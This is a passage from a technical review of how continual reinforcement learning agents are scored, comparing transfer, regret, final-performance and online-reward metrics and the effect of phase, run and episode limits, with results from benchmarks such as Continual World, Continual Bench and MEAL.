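The fraction is the agent's regret on the task divided by the reference agent's, where regret is the shortfall from perfect success. Suppose the reference area is 0.70 for each task in the example, so the reference regret is 0.30. The quick agent has a third of that regret, so its forward transfer is 1 − 0.10/0.30 = +0.67. The retentive agent has twice the reference regret, so its forward transfer is 1 − 0.60/0.30 = −1.0.

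Neither agent in the example has transferred anything. Each learns tasks 2 and 3 exactly as it learns task 1, which had no tasks before it. The scores of +0.67 and −1.0 show only that the quick agent learns faster than the reference agent and the retentive agent learns more slowly. If each agent were compared with its own performance from scratch, an area of 0.90 for the quick agent and 0.40 for the retentive one, both would score 0. To isolate transfer, the reference agent has to use the same learning algorithm and settings as the agent being scored. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on those settings.

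Forward transfer also has a lopsided range, since it can't exceed 1 but can fall very low on an easy task. With a reference area of 0.95, the retentive agent would score −11, enough to outweigh good results on several other tasks. If the reference area is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Wołczyk and colleagues avoided such easy tasks.

In the twenty-task Continual World sequence, the fine-tuning baseline had a mean forward transfer of 0.20, so its regret averaged 80% of the reference agent's. EWC scored −0.17. Perfect Memory scored −1.34, so its regret averaged 2.34 times the reference agent's.

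To estimate how much transfer a good agent could achieve, Wołczyk and colleagues measured the transfer between every pair of their ten tasks by training a network on one task and fine-tuning it on the other. For each task in the sequence, they took the best transfer from any single earlier task. These values averaged 0.46, more than twice what any method achieved. An agent that combined knowledge from several earlier tasks could in principle exceed that.

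CORA's *zero-shot forward transfer* instead measures how earlier training changes the agent's score on a task it has not yet trained on. Powers and colleagues subtract the untrained network's score at the start of the run from the agent's score on that task, then rescale the difference by the largest return. They chose this partly to avoid the computation that separate reference runs require. Both imaginary agents would score 0, since neither can do a task before its phase begins. An agent that failed at a new task at first but learned it in half the usual time would also score 0, even though its forward transfer as Continual World defines it could be high.

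Zero-shot transfer can also be high because the tests for two tasks overlap. In the MiniHack dungeon games, two hide-and-seek tasks have different training levels but the same test level. Powers and colleagues found notably high transfer between them, as they expected.

### Choosing the comparison agent in a changing world

A regret score means little unless the experimenter specifies what the comparison agent can know and do. The best fixed policy is a natural comparison when the environment stays the same, but it may perform poorly when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues designed each version of their grid world to have its own best policy, and the agent can't see which version it is in, so a policy that is best now will stop being best after a switch.

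If the three tasks in the example call for incompatible actions and the comparison policy can't tell them apart, the best it can do is always succeed in one phase and never in the other two, for an average of 0.33. Regret against this policy is then 0.33 − 0.90 = −0.57 for the quick agent and 0.33 − 0.40 = −0.07 for the retentive agent, so both did better than any such fixed policy could. Measured against the best policy for each phase, which always succeeds, their regrets are 0.10 and 0.60. The choice of comparison policy affects whether the retentive agent looks adequate or poor, but it doesn't change which agent is ahead, because both agents' scores are subtracted from the same number.

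Comparing an agent with the best policy for each phase, as Continual Bench in effect does, works when the experimenter decides when the tasks change. In Agar.io, conditions drift continuously, so any division into phases would be arbitrary. Shorter phases also set a higher standard for the agent. If each step were its own phase, the agent would be compared with one that makes the best possible choice at every step with full knowledge of what is coming, which no learner could do.

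Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging the agent from the situations it actually gets into. They reject the division into a training period and a test period: "All past experience is training, and all future experience is testing." At each step t, they ask how much more reward the agent could expect from then on if it changed its behaviour in some systematic way. They call such a change a *deviation*, written φ, and define its regret as

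ρ(φ) = (1/T) × Σ_t { E[G_t | φ, h_t] − E[G_t | agent, h_t] }, for t = 1 to T.

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, and G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^H r_{t+H} is the discounted reward over the next H steps. Both expectations start from the same history h_t, but the first assumes the agent applies the deviation from step t onwards, and the second assumes it continues without the deviation. Discounting restarts at each step t, so late situations count as much as early ones.

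The simplest deviation replaces the agent's behavior with one fixed policy. The score then compares the agent with that policy, averaged over the situations the agent reached. Bowling and Elelimy call an agent *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its regret approaches zero for every deviation in the set, whatever the environment. They argue that an agent must keep learning to meet this standard when the set consists of fixed policies and nothing is assumed about the environment.

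The alternative is *policy regret*, which compares the agent's reward with what the comparison policy would have earned if it had been in control from the beginning. That policy would have reached different situations, so the experimenter needs to know what would have happened in a run that never took place. They can find out by restarting the environment and running the comparison policy, but this is only possible in a simulator.

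Evaluators can, by contrast, estimate deviation regret from the agent's own record. They use *importance sampling*, which weights each action by its probability under the deviation divided by its probability under the agent's actual policy. For example, if the agent chose an action with probability 0.1 and the deviation would have chosen it with probability 0.5, the action gets a weight of 5. This works only if the agent behaves randomly enough to try every action the deviation might take.

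Deviation regret is measured from the agent's actual situation, so it also barely penalizes the agent for getting into a bad one. In Continual Bench, a block that fell off the table could not be put back without a reset. If an agent knocks the block off at step 1,000 of a million-step run with no resets, no policy can earn any reward after that. The agent's regret is therefore zero for the remaining 999,000 situations, and its average is close to zero. Another agent might keep the block on the table and succeed 70% of the time, when a fixed policy would succeed 80% of the time from the same situations. This second agent earns far more reward but has higher deviation regret. Policy regret would penalize the first agent for the fallen block for the rest of the run, because a more careful policy would have kept it on the table.

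Bowling and Elelimy accept that deviation regret does not rank agents, because two agents encounter different situations and so are judged by different comparisons. They recommend using it to judge whether an agent is adapting effectively to the situations it encounters, and acknowledge that leaderboards may still have to use expected discounted return.

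## When the two kinds of score disagree

The retentive imaginary agent scores higher on final performance (0.80 against 0.33), while the quick one scores higher on the area under the curve (0.90 against 0.40). These agents are extreme by design, but published experiments with real learning methods show the same reversal. Some agents in those experiments do well on both scores, so a trade-off is not inevitable.

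### Six tasks around one table

Liu and colleagues built Continual Bench partly to correct a fault they saw in Continual World. There, the same numbers can give the position of a door handle in one task and a drawer handle in another. When the arm pulls, the door handle swings in an arc but the drawer handle slides in a straight line. So the same action in what looks like the same situation has two different results, and an agent that doesn't know which task it is on can't learn to predict both.

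Continual Bench avoids the conflict by placing all six tasks around one table. A robot arm has to pick up and place a block, press a button, open a door, unplug a peg, close a window and close a tap. The agent observes 26 numbers, which always include the positions of all the objects, and only the reward changes when the task switches. Consecutive tasks are as far apart on the table as possible, so each switch greatly changes what the agent experiences. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and a run lasts 600 episodes, so the agent gets at most 300,000 steps for all six tasks.

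The experiment compared two kinds of agent. A *model-free* agent learns directly which actions to take. A *model-based* agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. The one tested here predicts the outcomes of 150 sequences of 15 actions, then repeats this twice with new sequences close to the best ones. It takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. It also receives the reward function for the current task, so it can plan for a new task as soon as the task switches.

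Liu and colleagues combined both kinds of agent with methods for reducing forgetting. Besides EWC, PackNet and Perfect Memory, they used Coreset, which stores a random sample of past experience for retraining, and SI (synaptic intelligence), which, like EWC, makes important weights harder to change. Their own proposal, the Online Agent, is model-based. It keeps running totals that summarise all its experience and recalculates part of its predictive model to fit them after every step, so new experience adds to the old instead of overwriting it.

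| Kind of agent | Method | Final performance (%) | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fine-tuning | 0.69 | 67.68 |
| Model-free | EWC | 31.45 | 77.38 |
| Model-free | Coreset | 37.31 | 77.97 |
| Model-free | Perfect Memory | 41.51 | 77.58 |
| Model-free | PackNet | 41.72 | 78.50 |
| Model-based | Fine-tuning | 24.86 | 37.74 |
| Model-based | SI | 39.96 | 33.57 |
| Model-based | Coreset | 61.83 | 30.83 |
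| Model-based | Perfect Memory | 73.09 | 30.95 |
| Model-based | Online Agent | 72.93 | 27.62 |

Among the model-free agents, fine-tuning has by far the worst final performance but the lowest regret (lower is better). PackNet has the best final performance and the highest regret. Averaged over training, fine-tuning succeeded at the current task about 32% of the time and PackNet about 22%.

These figures have no error bars, although the learning curves for the model-based agents average seven runs. The other four model-free methods have regrets within 1.2 points of each other, so PackNet's last place among them means little. The gap of about ten points between fine-tuning and the rest is less likely to be due to chance.

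Forgetting earlier tasks can't fully explain fine-tuning's final score of 0.69%. An agent that forgot the first five tasks but still did the sixth perfectly would score 16.7%. An average of 0.69% over six tasks means the agent succeeded in at most about 4% of its attempts at the last task, which it had just been practising. Its low regret must come from earlier phases, or from skill at the last task that it lost before the run ended.

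The model-based agents show no such reversal. Fine-tuning is worst on both scores. The Online Agent has the lowest regret and is within 0.2 points of the best final performance. A likely reason is that a model of how the arm and the objects move is useful for every task, so an agent that retains it has less to learn when the next task begins. A policy for pressing a button is much less useful for opening a door. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model-free agents had high regret because their policies and estimates of future reward were hard to adapt quickly.

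The Online Agent's lead of 3.3 points in regret over Perfect Memory may be partly due to more frequent updates. It updates its model after every step, while the other model-based agents update theirs every 250 steps, because retraining a deep network at every step would take too much computation. Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) also report in *ProgAgent* that their agent, which learns its reward function from videos of experts, beats Perfect Memory on Continual Bench.

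### Transfer in Continual World

Continual World has a similar pattern. Its measure of learning speed is forward transfer, which is positive if an agent learns a task faster than a reference agent that starts from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues report these results for the twenty-task sequence:

| Method | Final performance | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.80 | +0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | −0.17 |
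| MAS | 0.51 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| L2 | 0.43 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | +0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | +0.20 |

L2, MAS and VCL all penalise changes to the network, as EWC does. L2 protects every weight equally, MAS (memory-aware synapses) protects the weights that most affect the network's output, and VCL (variational continual learning) treats the weights as uncertain and penalises departures from what it inferred about them on earlier tasks.

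Fine-tuning has the worst final performance but the best transfer. EWC scores 0.55 higher than fine-tuning on final performance and 0.37 lower on transfer. PackNet does well on both, and its transfer is indistinguishable from fine-tuning's (the 90% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 0.23 for PackNet and 0.17 to 0.23 for fine-tuning). Perfect Memory does badly on both. Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise final performance, so some methods might have transferred better with different settings.

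The four methods that use penalties rank in almost the same order on both scores. None of them has a forgetting score above 0.02, so their final performance differs almost entirely because of how well they first learned each task. L2 forgot as little as EWC but learned less. The two scores disagree mainly when the comparison includes methods that forget nearly everything, such as fine-tuning and A-GEM.

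Every method had lower transfer on the second pass through the ten tasks than on the first, even though an agent that has already practised a task should learn it faster. Fine-tuning's transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08 and PackNet's from 0.21 to 0.17. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lost some of their ability to learn, or that the methods and the experimental setting may have hindered exploration.

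### Why protecting old skills can slow new learning

A penalty on weight changes reduces forgetting by making the network less flexible. If the best solution to a new task requires a large change to a weight that matters for an old task, the agent either learns a worse solution or takes longer to learn a good one.

PackNet lets new tasks use its frozen weights, which may be why it learned as fast as fine-tuning in Continual World. In Continual Bench it learned more slowly than fine-tuning, and its regret was about eleven points higher. The two benchmarks differ in tasks, budgets and phase length, and we can't tell from these results which difference matters.

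Replay slows learning in a different way, because old examples make up part of each update. Halfway through the last phase of Continual World, Perfect Memory has stored 19.5 million steps, of which only 0.5 million come from the current task. If it samples uniformly from everything stored, about 13 of the 512 examples in each update come from the current task. The fine-tuning baseline uses 128 examples per update, all from the current task. Perfect Memory's critic also has to estimate values for every task at once.

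The model-based version of Perfect Memory in Continual Bench largely avoids this problem. At each update, it trains on all its stored data until its predictions stop improving, so it can learn from the new examples as well as the old. However, the computation this requires grows with the length of the agent's life.

Memory can also speed up learning. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with sequences of three tasks, in which practice on task A helps with task C but practice on task B helps less or does harm. An ideal agent that learns A, then B, then C should do at least as well on C as one that goes straight from A to C. But learning B in between reduced the benefit of A, even for agents designed to resist forgetting, and these agents often did no better on C than fine-tuned ones. An agent that could still use what it learned from A when it reached C would improve on both kinds of score.

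### Practice that earns nothing

In Continual World and Continual Bench, both scores come from tests of frozen copies of the agent. Sharma and colleagues instead compared the final policy's performance with the reward the agent collected while learning. Their robots get very few resets, so the robots must undo each success before practising again.

In one task, a gripper has to bring a mug to one of four marked places on a table, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step the mug is there. Besides a standard algorithm, Sharma and colleagues tested three methods designed for learning without resets. Forward-backward RL alternates between doing the task and undoing it. R3L alternates between doing the task and seeking out unfamiliar situations. VaPRL gives itself a planned series of starting points to practise from. The figures are means over five runs, with standard errors in brackets:

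| Method | Success of the final policy | Average reward while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Forward-backward RL | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.005 (0.001) |
| R3L | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.001 (0.000) |
| VaPRL | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.009 (0.000) |

The standard algorithm has the worst final policy but the highest average reward. Its lead in reward over VaPRL is smaller than its own standard error, but its lead over R3L is clearer. R3L earned about a twelfth as much reward as the standard algorithm while learning, yet its final policy succeeded three times as often. R3L spent much of its training moving the mug to unfamiliar places. This earned no reward, but it apparently made R3L much better at bringing the mug back.

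Results on the other five tasks were mixed. R3L led on both scores in two tasks, picking up a light bulb with a robot hand and walking a four-legged robot to set points inside a pen. On the door-closing task, VaPRL had the highest average reward, 0.57, and a final success rate of 0.94, close to the best. In a simulated kitchen, the standard algorithm earned the most reward while learning, but all the final policies were about equally poor. Almost no method worked on the last task, inserting a peg. Sharma and colleagues conclude that good performance over an agent's lifetime doesn't necessarily lead to a good final policy, but that training for a good final policy can also improve lifetime performance.

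### The case for testing a frozen agent

Powers and colleagues defend pausing by listing three questions it can help answer: how well the agent now does on past tasks, how its experience helps it learn new ones, and how well it would cope with an environment it hasn't seen.

The first and third questions require a separate test. While an agent opens doors, its reward doesn't measure whether it can still press a button, so without a test the experimenter would have to wait for the old task to return. A test in unseen situations can be just as informative. Sharma and colleagues took policies that had learned the mug task and started them from positions spread evenly over the available space. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while VaPRL's lost 2%. This weakness could not have been found from the average reward earned in training. To answer the second question,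 an experimenter can compare the reward an experienced agent earns while learning a new task with what a beginner earns, which takes a second run but no pause in training.

Sharma and colleagues give a more practical reason for judging a robot on its final policy. They regard reward over the agent's lifetime as the ideal measure for agents that operate continually in changing surroundings. But a robot may need a very large number of attempts to learn a task, and its owner may be unable to keep resetting the scene once the robot is at work. It then makes sense to let the robot practise first and test the policy it ends up with. The case for a separate test is much weaker if either constraint is absent. For example, a robot in a sorting plant gets a steady supply of new objects and can learn on the job, and a robot that has already learned how to adapt quickly may need only a few attempts.

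A final test also encourages useful practice. It gives the door-closing robot a reason to open the door and try again instead of staying where it collects reward.

How much the final policy should count depends on how long it will be in use. Suppose each imaginary agent trains for 300,000 steps, then works as a frozen copy that divides its time equally among the three tasks. If we value each period by its number of steps times the success rate, training is worth 0.90 × 300,000 = 270,000 for the quick agent and 0.40 × 300,000 = 120,000 for the retentive one. After training, the quick agent gains 0.33 per step and the retentive agent 0.80, so the retentive agent catches up after 150,000/(0.80 − 0.33), or about 320,000 steps of use. For a robot that will do its job unchanged for years, the final test is almost all that matters. If training takes place in a simulator where failures do no harm,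 only the final test matters, however briefly the policy is used.

### The case for scoring the agent as it learns

An agent that never stops learning has no final policy. The experimenter can freeze a copy when the run ends, but the copy's score may be a poor guide to what the agent would do next. A copy of the quick agent frozen at the end of its run fails every attempt at task 1. If task 1 returned and the agent relearned it at the original speed, the agent would succeed half the time after 10,000 steps and always after 20,000.

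Over a return visit of 100,000 steps, the quick agent would average 0.90 and the retentive agent 0.80, so remembering would not have been worthwhile even though the old task came back. Over a visit of only 2,000 steps, the quick agent would average 0.05 and the retentive agent still 0.80. The main attraction of online reward is that memory affects the score exactly as much as it helps the agent during the run. The drawback is that the score reflects only what happens during the run. If a robot needs to know how to shut off a gas leak, but no leak occurs during the run, its online reward will be the same whether it remembers how or forgets.

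In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many agents should keep learning after deployment. They consider agents that are too limited to find or represent the best policy but still receive a reward signal once deployed. What such an agent faces can change because of its own actions, outside events, new goals set by its owners, or situations it hasn't met before. They accept that a fixed policy is enough when further learning can't improve the result. For example, more learning would not improve the results of a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

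Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers take 1.5 to 2 hours to collect users' responses, update the model and release the new version. Behdin and colleagues report that it showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In another example, the ride company Lyft uses a system that learns from each match between a driver and a passenger. Each match also moves a driver, which affects the matches possible later. They credit the system with more than $30 million a year in additional revenue.

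Both succeed on online measures, but revenue and acceptance rates reflect everything about a system, including how good it was to begin with. A comparison with a frozen copy of the same system would better isolate the value of continued learning. For Cursor Tab, the two kinds of score can nearly coincide, because the model doesn't change between releases. The acceptance rate for one release therefore measures both the performance of a frozen policy and part of the system's online performance.

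### Freezing an agent in a changing game

Mohamed and colleagues compared frozen and learning agents in AgarCL, their environment based on Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells, and its reward is the change in the cell's mass. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena. If a bigger cell eats it, the agent starts again at its original size, but the arena doesn't reset and the bigger cell keeps the mass it gained.

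The full game has eight computer-controlled opponents and 500 pellets. None of three standard algorithms learned to play it well in 160 million frames, so there was no good policy to freeze. Mohamed and colleagues therefore made the game easier, with 1,024 pellets and faster replacement of eaten ones, and trained agents with PPO, the most reliable of the three algorithms across their tests. Over ten random seeds, the policies they froze after 32 million and 48 million steps at first performed about as well as the agents that were still learning, but then their performance collapsed.

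Mohamed and colleagues report that with four opponents instead of eight, PPO learned a fairly stable way of collecting pellets and avoiding opponents, and freezing it did not cause the same decline. They take the contrast as evidence that a more complex world makes continued learning more valuable. But in another test with four opponents and 500 pellets, described in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, the policy frozen at 32 million steps did collapse. The one frozen at 48 million steps did not, though Mohamed and colleagues suspect it would have if they had waited longer. So the number of opponents alone doesn't determine whether a frozen policy collapses.

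The collapse also doesn't show that every fixed policy would fail, only that the policies PPO had reached by those two points did. The rules of AgarCL stay the same throughout, while the agent's size and the state of the arena change. A policy with enough experience of being large, small, hunted and safe might keep working without further updates.

Continued learning did not guarantee success either. In the same easier game, ordinary PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames, even though it never stopped updating. Mohamed and colleagues then added three techniques meant to keep a network able to learn, by resetting little-used parts of it or by shrinking its weights and adding random changes. These versions did not drop in the same way and tended to score higher, but results varied widely between runs and none of the agents played well.

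## Step limits and what they do to the results

PPO's decline in AgarCL showed up only because the experimenters trained it for tens of millions of frames. A shorter run would have ended before PPO got worse. Experimenters limit the number of environment steps per phase, per run and per episode, and each of these limits can change which agent performs best.

### What a run costs

Limits on phases and runs exist mainly because task sequences are slow to train. With twenty machines, an experimenter could train a separate agent on each of Continual World's twenty tasks in about 5 hours. Training one agent on the whole sequence takes about 100 hours however many machines are available, because each phase starts from the weights that the previous phase produced. Wołczyk and colleagues think these long training times have pushed researchers towards toy problems. Repeated runs can go in parallel,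 but each one still uses machine time. Twenty seeds for each of eight methods, at 100 hours a run, take 16,000 hours, or nearly two years on one machine.

Testing also takes steps, and adding tasks increases testing steps faster than training steps. Continual World's 1,000 probes take 40 million steps, twice as many as training. Doubling the sequence to forty tasks would double both the number of probes and the number of tasks each probe tests, so testing would take 160 million steps and training 40 million. In MEAL, Tomilin and colleagues say most benchmarks have only 5 to 15 tasks because they combine sequential training with repeated testing.

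Limits on compute and storage also restrict which experiments people run. *COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used sequences of 4, 8 or 16 tasks built from the video game Doom. It kept the task order fixed because testing random orders would have taken too many runs. It also left Perfect Memory out of the eight-task comparisons because the method needed too much storage, although it had done about as well as PackNet on four tasks.

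| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps per visit to a task | Passes through the tasks | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, Atari games | 6 | 50 million frames | 5 | 1.5 billion frames | weeks |
| CORA, Procgen games | 6 | 5 million frames | 5 | 150 million frames | several days |
| Continual World | 10 | 1 million | 2 | 20 million | about 100 hours on 8 processor cores |
| COOM, shortest sequence | 4 | 200,000 | 1 | 800,000 | 16 to 17 hours for most methods |
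| MEAL, longest sequence | 100 | 100 million | 1 | 10 billion | about 4 hours on one graphics processor |

The 2021 and 2022 versions of CORA both give the Procgen total as 125 million frames, but six games at 5 million frames each, repeated five times, make 150 million. CORA also counts game frames, which may not be the same as environment steps. If an agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, 50 million frames contain 12.5 million decisions.

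MEAL is fast because it runs both the kitchens and the learning on a graphics processor and simulates 2,048 copies of a kitchen at once. It processes nearly 700,000 steps per second, compared with about 56 in Continual World. The phases still have to run in sequence, but each takes only about two minutes.

The totals in the table are a poor guide to how much an agent can learn. A MEAL phase has 100 times as many steps as a Continual World phase, but the agent makes only 15,616 learning updates in it, compared with almost a million in Continual World. Each MEAL update draws on far more experience. MEAL's steps are also spread over 2,048 copies of the kitchen, so each copy runs for only about 49,000 steps. A robot with one body couldn't gather experience in parallel like this. For this reason, Powers and colleagues set a tight limit on frames in CORA's household tasks, as a first attempt to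 match what would be feasible in the real world.

### Steps per task

The two imaginary agents show how phase length can decide a ranking. Suppose they learn at the same speeds as before. The quick agent needs 20,000 steps to master a task, and the retentive agent gains 0.8 over 100,000 steps. Only the length of the three phases changes:

| Steps per phase | Final performance, quick | Final performance, retentive | Area under the curve, quick | Area under the curve, retentive |
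|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 40,000 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The quick agent always ends the run with one task out of three. The retentive agent ends with 0.8 × Δ/100,000 on every task, which equals one third when the phase length Δ is about 42,000 steps. The quick agent therefore has the higher final performance when phases are shorter than that, and the retentive agent does when they are longer. With five tasks the crossover drops to 25,000 steps, and with seven or more the retentive agent scores higher at any phase length.

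Phase length also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Wołczyk and colleagues chose tasks that suited phases of 1 million steps. With phases of 10 million steps, some of their ten tasks might have been too easy to show differences between the methods, and some of the tasks they rejected might have been suitable.

So far each task has appeared only once. Suppose instead that the three tasks keep repeating in the same order, with each visit lasting 20,000 steps. The quick agent forgets each task before it returns, so it averages 0.50 on every visit. The retentive agent resumes where it stopped. It averages 0.08 on its first visit to a task, then 0.24, 0.40, 0.56 and 0.72, so it outscores the quick agent from the fourth visit onwards. By the end of the fifth visit it has reached its ceiling of 0.8, and it stays there.

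That advantage disappears with longer visits. If each visit lasts more than 50,000 steps, the quick agent averages over 0.8 even though it relearns the task from scratch every time, and the retentive agent never catches up.

Kumar et al. found a similar pattern with real neural networks, although their agents classified images of handwritten digits and did no reinforcement learning. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed way and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labeled as a 5. Little of what an agent learned in one task could therefore help with another. The sequence alternated between one recurring task and new tasks. At each time step the agent received 16 images, predicted their labels and made one learning update. Its score was its average accuracy on the images as they arrived.

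One agent kept its network and up to a million stored examples throughout. The other erased both after every task and started again with random weights. Erasing lowered the average accuracy when tasks lasted 2,000 time steps, because relearning the recurring task took up a large part of each visit, but it made only a slight difference when tasks lasted 20,000 time steps.

The effect would probably be larger in a more demanding test. In this one, remembering could help with only half of the tasks, and even the short tasks were long enough for the agent to see each of a task's 400 images 80 times.

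Kumar et al. then repeated the long version with smaller networks to represent a tight limit on computation, which they treat as part of the problem. They cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 100, 25 and finally 10. As the network shrank, the agent that erased everything began to win. With 10 units per layer, the agent that kept everything got worse over time because such a small network couldn't retain the old tasks while learning new ones.

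### Steps per run

The length of the run matters even when the phase length is fixed. With visits of 20,000 steps, the retentive agent overtakes the quick agent on its fourth visit to each task, but the early visits hold down its overall average. After six passes through the three tasks, the retentive agent has averaged 0.47 and the quick agent 0.50. After seven, the retentive agent has averaged 0.51. An experimenter who measured online performance would therefore prefer the quick agent after 360,000 steps and the retentive agent after 420,000. On final performance, the retentive agent takes the lead much sooner, after the third pass, when it has reached 0.48 on every task.

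MEAL provides a real example. Tomilin and colleagues found that the length of the sequence mattered far more for EWC than for Online EWC. These are the final scores on the easiest kitchens:

| Kitchens in the sequence | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 |

EWC sums the importance of each weight over all past kitchens, while Online EWC multiplies its running total by 0.9 before adding the importance from the newest kitchen. If a weight has an importance of 1 in every kitchen, its total after ten kitchens is 10 under EWC and 6.5 under Online EWC. After a hundred kitchens, the EWC total is 100, while the Online EWC total has levelled off at 10.

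EWC's average does not show how early its problems begin. Multiplying each average by the number of kitchens gives totals of 16, 20 and 23, so going from twenty kitchens to a hundred added only about as much to the total as two well-learned kitchens would. On a sequence of medium-difficulty kitchens, Tomilin and colleagues saw EWC's performance level off after about twenty. A ten-task benchmark would have ended just before the two methods' results diverged.

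Longer task sequences might change some published rankings, though others would probably stay the same. Wołczyk and colleagues report that their findings held on a sequence of thirty tasks, but that is still short by MEAL's standards.

Longer runs can also reveal that a network is losing its ability to learn. In MEAL, Tomilin and colleagues repeatedly trained the fine-tuning baseline on the same ten kitchens. Over ten passes, the area under its reward curve was on average 20% smaller in the later passes than in the first, and 51% of network units were almost inactive, compared with 41% after a single pass. They had found no such decline in COOM when an agent went through its tasks ten times. But the COOM runs lasted 4 million or 8 million steps, while the MEAL run lasted 10 billion. The games and learning algorithms also differed, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference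 in results.

A longer sequence can also help an agent, because early tasks may prepare it for later ones. COOM's four-task sequences are identical to the second halves of its eight-task sequences, so the same tasks can be compared with and without four earlier ones. Averaged over six methods, scores were about 13% higher with the earlier tasks when only the look of the game and its enemies changed, and 4% higher when the goals changed too. But the score for L2, which penalises all weight changes equally, fell from 0.80 to 0.54 on the tasks with changing goals.

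### When the agent's designer knows the limit

In most benchmarks, an agent's designer knows how long each phase will last and can plan for it. Continual World and COOM both restart random exploration for 10,000 steps at every task switch, which is 1% of a phase in Continual World and 5% in COOM. COOM's software also lowers the learning rate during each task and restores it when the next one begins. PackNet must be given the number of tasks in advance. Tomilin and colleagues attribute part of its success in COOM to short sequences with clear boundaries.

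How much an agent should explore depends on how long it can use what it finds. In an example from Kumar et al., the agent repeatedly chooses one of two coins to toss and gets a reward of 1 for heads. Coin 1 lands heads 80% of the time. Coin 2 either always lands heads or never does, with equal probability, and at each toss there is some chance that a new coin, drawn the same way, replaces it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent should try coin 2 now and then, because a good one will last about 1,000 tosses. If a replacement arrives at almost every toss, the agent should stay with coin 1, because anything it learns about coin 2 is immediately out of date.

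A known deadline has a similar effect. Suppose nobody replaces coin 2, but the game ends after n tosses. An agent that starts with coin 2 expects 0.5 from the first toss and 0.9 from each later one, since it keeps a good coin and otherwise switches to coin 1. Staying with coin 1 throughout earns 0.8n. Trying coin 2 is therefore worthwhile only if

0.5 + 0.9(n − 1) > 0.8n,

which means that n must be greater than 4. With four tosses or fewer to go, the agent has no reason to find out about coin 2.

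If the score is online reward, a designer who knows when the run ends can raise the score by switching off exploration shortly before the end. If the score is final performance, exploring during the run doesn't lower it, and the designer might use the last few thousand steps to retrain the agent on stored examples of old tasks. Neither trick would help an agent whose environment changes without warning. An agent that has cut its learning rate on the assumption that the task will continue will adapt slowly if the task changes early. Experimenters can make such planning harder by drawing phase lengths at random and keeping them secret.

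The experimenter could also switch tasks when the agent reaches a set score. With a threshold of 0.8, the quick agent would get through the three tasks in 48,000 steps and the retentive agent in 300,000. Both would average 0.40 during training, because both climb steadily from 0 to 0.8. The large difference in speed would appear only in the number of steps used, not in the area under the curve, so the experimenter would have to report both. Final performance would be 0.27 for the quick agent and 0.80 for the retentive one.

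A run that uses a threshold still needs a step limit. If the threshold were 0.9, the retentive agent would never leave task 1. Noisy probes can also move an agent to the next task too soon. An agent whose true success rate is 70% has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least eight of ten attempts, and a 91% chance of doing so in at least one of five separate probes. And if the next task is harder, an agent that maximises its reward over the whole run can earn more by staying just below the threshold.

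### Time limits and true endings

An episode may end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over, or because it reaches the experimenter's time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents often learn badly when their software treats both kinds of ending the same way.

The problem comes from the way most algorithms estimate the *value* of a state, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′. The algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards

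- r, if the episode has truly ended;
- r + γ × v(s′), if it continues.

Here v(s′) is the current estimate for the new state and γ is the discount factor. This use of one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*.

If a robot earns a reward of 1 on every step and could go on forever, the value of its state is 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. When the software treats the time limit as a true ending, the target on the last step is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The robot has no clock, so it can't tell the last step from any other, and its value estimate settles somewhere between the conflicting targets.

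According to Pardo and colleagues, the right solution depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should be able to see how much time remains. In one example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn 1. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step to jump. An agent that can't see the remaining time can't do this, so its best policy is never to jump.

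If the experimenter uses the limit only to give the agent varied starting points in training, the agent should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues tried both solutions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With 300-step episodes and a clock, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the episode had continued. With bootstrapping at the time limit, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

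The first of these agents would do well in probes with the same 300-step limit but badly in a continuous run. The designer of a continual test therefore has to decide whether an episode limit is a real deadline or just a convenience in training.

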